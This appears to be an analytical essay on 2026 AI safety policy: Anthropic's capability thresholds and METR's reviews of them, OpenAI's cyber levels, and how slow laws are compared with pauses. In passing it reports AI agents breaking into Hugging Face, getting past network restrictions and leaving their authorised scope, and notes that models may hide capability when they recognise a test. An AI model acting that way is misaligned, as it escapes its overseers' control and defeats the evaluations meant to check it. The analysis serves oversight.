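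It can be reasonable to revise a policy written for models nobody had seen yet, but version 3.0, from February 2026, also weakened the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of protections if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is that a pause by one company doesn't stop the others, so dangerous models would arrive anyway. If so, the margin has to cover the whole response time, and two months would no longer be nearly enough.

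### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is also supposed to give early warning. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on version 3.1 of the policy, says the threshold is crossed if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Because of diminishing returns, a person who gets four times as much done doesn't make progress twice as fast.

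In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The model had reached the top of the tests meant to decide this, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers. METR (2026) reviewed this evidence in May and found it inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating it completely.

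METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of what it had learned since the release. Its own tests had found the model incapable of research in important areas, and nobody had reported the model automating such an area. Anthropic was probably right, but some of the best evidence became available only after its decision.

In April, Anthropic had to explain why Mythos Preview had scored above the trend of its earlier models. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains came from human research. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. Mowshowitz points out that the argument covers only past gains, because any help Mythos Preview gave researchers would only show up in later models. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below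 the threshold too, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

By July, Anthropic was describing Opus 5 as "not close" to substituting for its researchers and below the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its August report kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating because models had saturated the best task-based tests.

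An external review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, 113 days after that date. At the recent pace of progress, the time horizons of the best models would have roughly doubled in that time.

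A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz accepted most of the company's other risk decisions but objected to this one, accusing Anthropic in a heading of gaslighting its readers. He cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and possibly three times. Cotra, whom he quotes, also thought after reading the report and the policy that the threshold had "already been crossed".

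Whether they are right depends on a detail in the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that keeps building better AI.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the total change of pace, but AI didn't cause all of it. Let T be the current pace divided by the old one, and suppose, as before, that AI causes 80% of the increase. The pace with AI divided by the pace without it is then

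a = T / (1 + 0.2(T − 1))

| Total change of pace (T) | Part due to AI (a) | Doubled by AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | No |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | No |
| 2.67 | 2.00 | Just |
| 3 | 2.14 | Yes |

Anthropic's decision is defensible on METR's central figures but wrong at the upper end of METR's range. An inability argument has to hold at the upper end, because its purpose is to rule the danger out. If the threshold is an early warning, a plausible crossing should arguably be enough to trigger it, and Mowshowitz has the better case. A false alarm would lead to some extra security and monitoring, which Anthropic says it will need anyway. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November to publish, "in the coming weeks", the company's own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

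### Which score would count as dangerous?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic was quite cautious about the first. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because testers thought the model might help beginners. The laboratory trial that summer then found no clear benefit for beginners from similar models, so the protections may have been early.

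CB-2 is harder to judge because the relevant users are experts. In April, Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview through expert testing, uplift trials and automated tests. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It updated the threshold's definition in August and decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision. In his view, Anthropic's method amounts to gathering data and then going by feel, and he thinks it mostly leads to good decisions. But he wanted to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

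Without such a number, nobody outside the company can tell how much margin is left. A fixed number also has problems, because Anthropic has changed its exercises from model to model, and a score in one may mean little in the next. The company could keep one exercise unchanged for comparison and, before running it, publish the score that would count as crossing the threshold. This would still require many judgements, but the company would make them before anybody knew whether they would delay a release.

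Once a model has crossed a threshold, its safety depends on the protections working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic then gave itself a worse rating for known weapons than it had in February. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and was more surprised that Anthropic chose to disclose them. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it took longer to find the lapse than the six-month detection delay D in the earlier hypothetical example, even though a developer's own safeguards should be much easier to check than a model's hidden abilities.

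### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets two levels for models that could carry out cyberattacks. Roughly, a model is High if it could automate attacks on reasonably well defended targets, and Critical if it could break into many hardened, essential systems without human help. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

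The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of 5 February 2026 describes the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability at launch. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had not shown that the model reached that level. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers.

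The two designations are 208 days apart, or just under seven months. This only approximates how long the gap took to close. The skill rose faster than the dates suggest if GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't really High, and more slowly if an earlier model had already been High without anyone noticing. The end date is also a company's judgement rather than the day when a catastrophe became possible. But seven months is one of the few estimates available for a dangerous skill, and it is much shorter than the 18 months the hypothetical developer needed.

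By September, OpenAI's case for releasing the model no longer depended on the model lacking cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Help Net Security describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both companies now argue that their models could do harm but that filters and access rules will prevent it. That argument may well be sound, but the models' weaknesses in other areas don't support it. The warning also wasn't based only on testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before the company announced that any of its models might be Critical.

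### Why upper limits are getting harder to find

A success on a test shows that a model can do something. Developers who make an inability argument need an upper limit on what it can do, and a fixed test provides one only while the model keeps failing. Even then the limit can be surprisingly loose. If a model fails all of n independent tasks, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

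p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. Ten failures out of ten rule out only a success rate above 26%, and fifty out of fifty a rate above 5.8%. An attacker who could make fifty independent attempts undetected, each with a 5.8% chance, would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To rule out rates above 1%, the model would have to fail about 300 tasks in a row.

When a model succeeds at nearly everything, even this loose limit disappears. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and an argument that the model lacks a capability depends on the upper bound. Evaluators can address this by adding longer tasks, but they have to measure how long people need to complete them. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or 80 working weeks, not including failed attempts or task design. Several people can work at once,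 but only if enough suitable specialists are available.

The test tasks may not stay useful for long, as Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score can come from caution or concealment instead of inability.

Evaluators can partly replace fixed tests with uplift trials, records of how staff use models, and outside reviewers who see a developer's internal data. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders with this access can find real faults, but Mother Jones points out that the companies still decide who gets it. Anthropic says that six people from METR can use its offices and talk to its researchers almost as if they worked there, but they have much less independence than is expected of bank examiners. A developer could presumably end a voluntary arrangement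 when the findings were most inconvenient.

Governments have even less information because they may not see unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously and agreeing in advance on triggers for reassessing plans. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about one working week at a 50% success rate, so the first trigger may be only one or two doublings away. Such a trigger is useful if officials have also decided what they will do when it is reached.

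### Laws take years and pauses take days

These are some of the response times from the period, with the interval between OpenAI's two cyber levels for comparison:

| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber level, High to Critical | February 2026 | September 2026 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's broad pause after an agent got past network restrictions | 20 September 2026 | by 25 September 2026 | up to 5 days |
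| Illinois's AI law, signing to first audits | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 17 months |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to first high-risk duties | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |

The legal figures leave out the time it took to draft the laws and agree on them. Start dates can also slip. EU lawmakers first planned to start the high-risk duties in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the start moved to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some duties. These duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so the delay doesn't leave a gap in protection against engineered viruses. The faster EU row covers duties for general-purpose models, and even that took longer than the seven months.

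If a state had signed a law like Illinois's on the day OpenAI first treated a model as High, with the same 17 months to prepare, audits would have begun in July 2027, ten months after Astra reached Critical.

Some technical protections also take a long time to build. In a 2026 update on its safety goals, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which would make models harder to steal, would be feasible within one or two years. It added that powerful AI may be developed in that time. A company that starts building such a protection at the first warning could therefore finish too late.

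Pauses are much faster. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. The Press Trust of India reported that after the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

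These responses did some good by stopping particular training runs, giving engineers time to add controls, and keeping a model with a known fault away from the public. They also show that a company can respond within days when the danger is inside its own computers and its managers agree that it exists.

But a company can't pause until somebody notices a problem, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that the agents attacking Hugging Face were probably its own. The company that pauses also decides when to resume, and its competitors may carry on in the meantime. A pause can't recall model weights that a developer has already published, repair a hospital's network, or check orders for dangerous genetic material. Other organizations are responsible for those last two protections, which take much longer than two weeks to build.

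Governments can also act quickly if they accept weaker measures. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A regulator could order a pause within days if it already had the legal power and staff with access to the models. Legislators would have to grant that power while the dangerous capability was still missing, when the claim that the gap is a safety buffer makes it easiest to delay.
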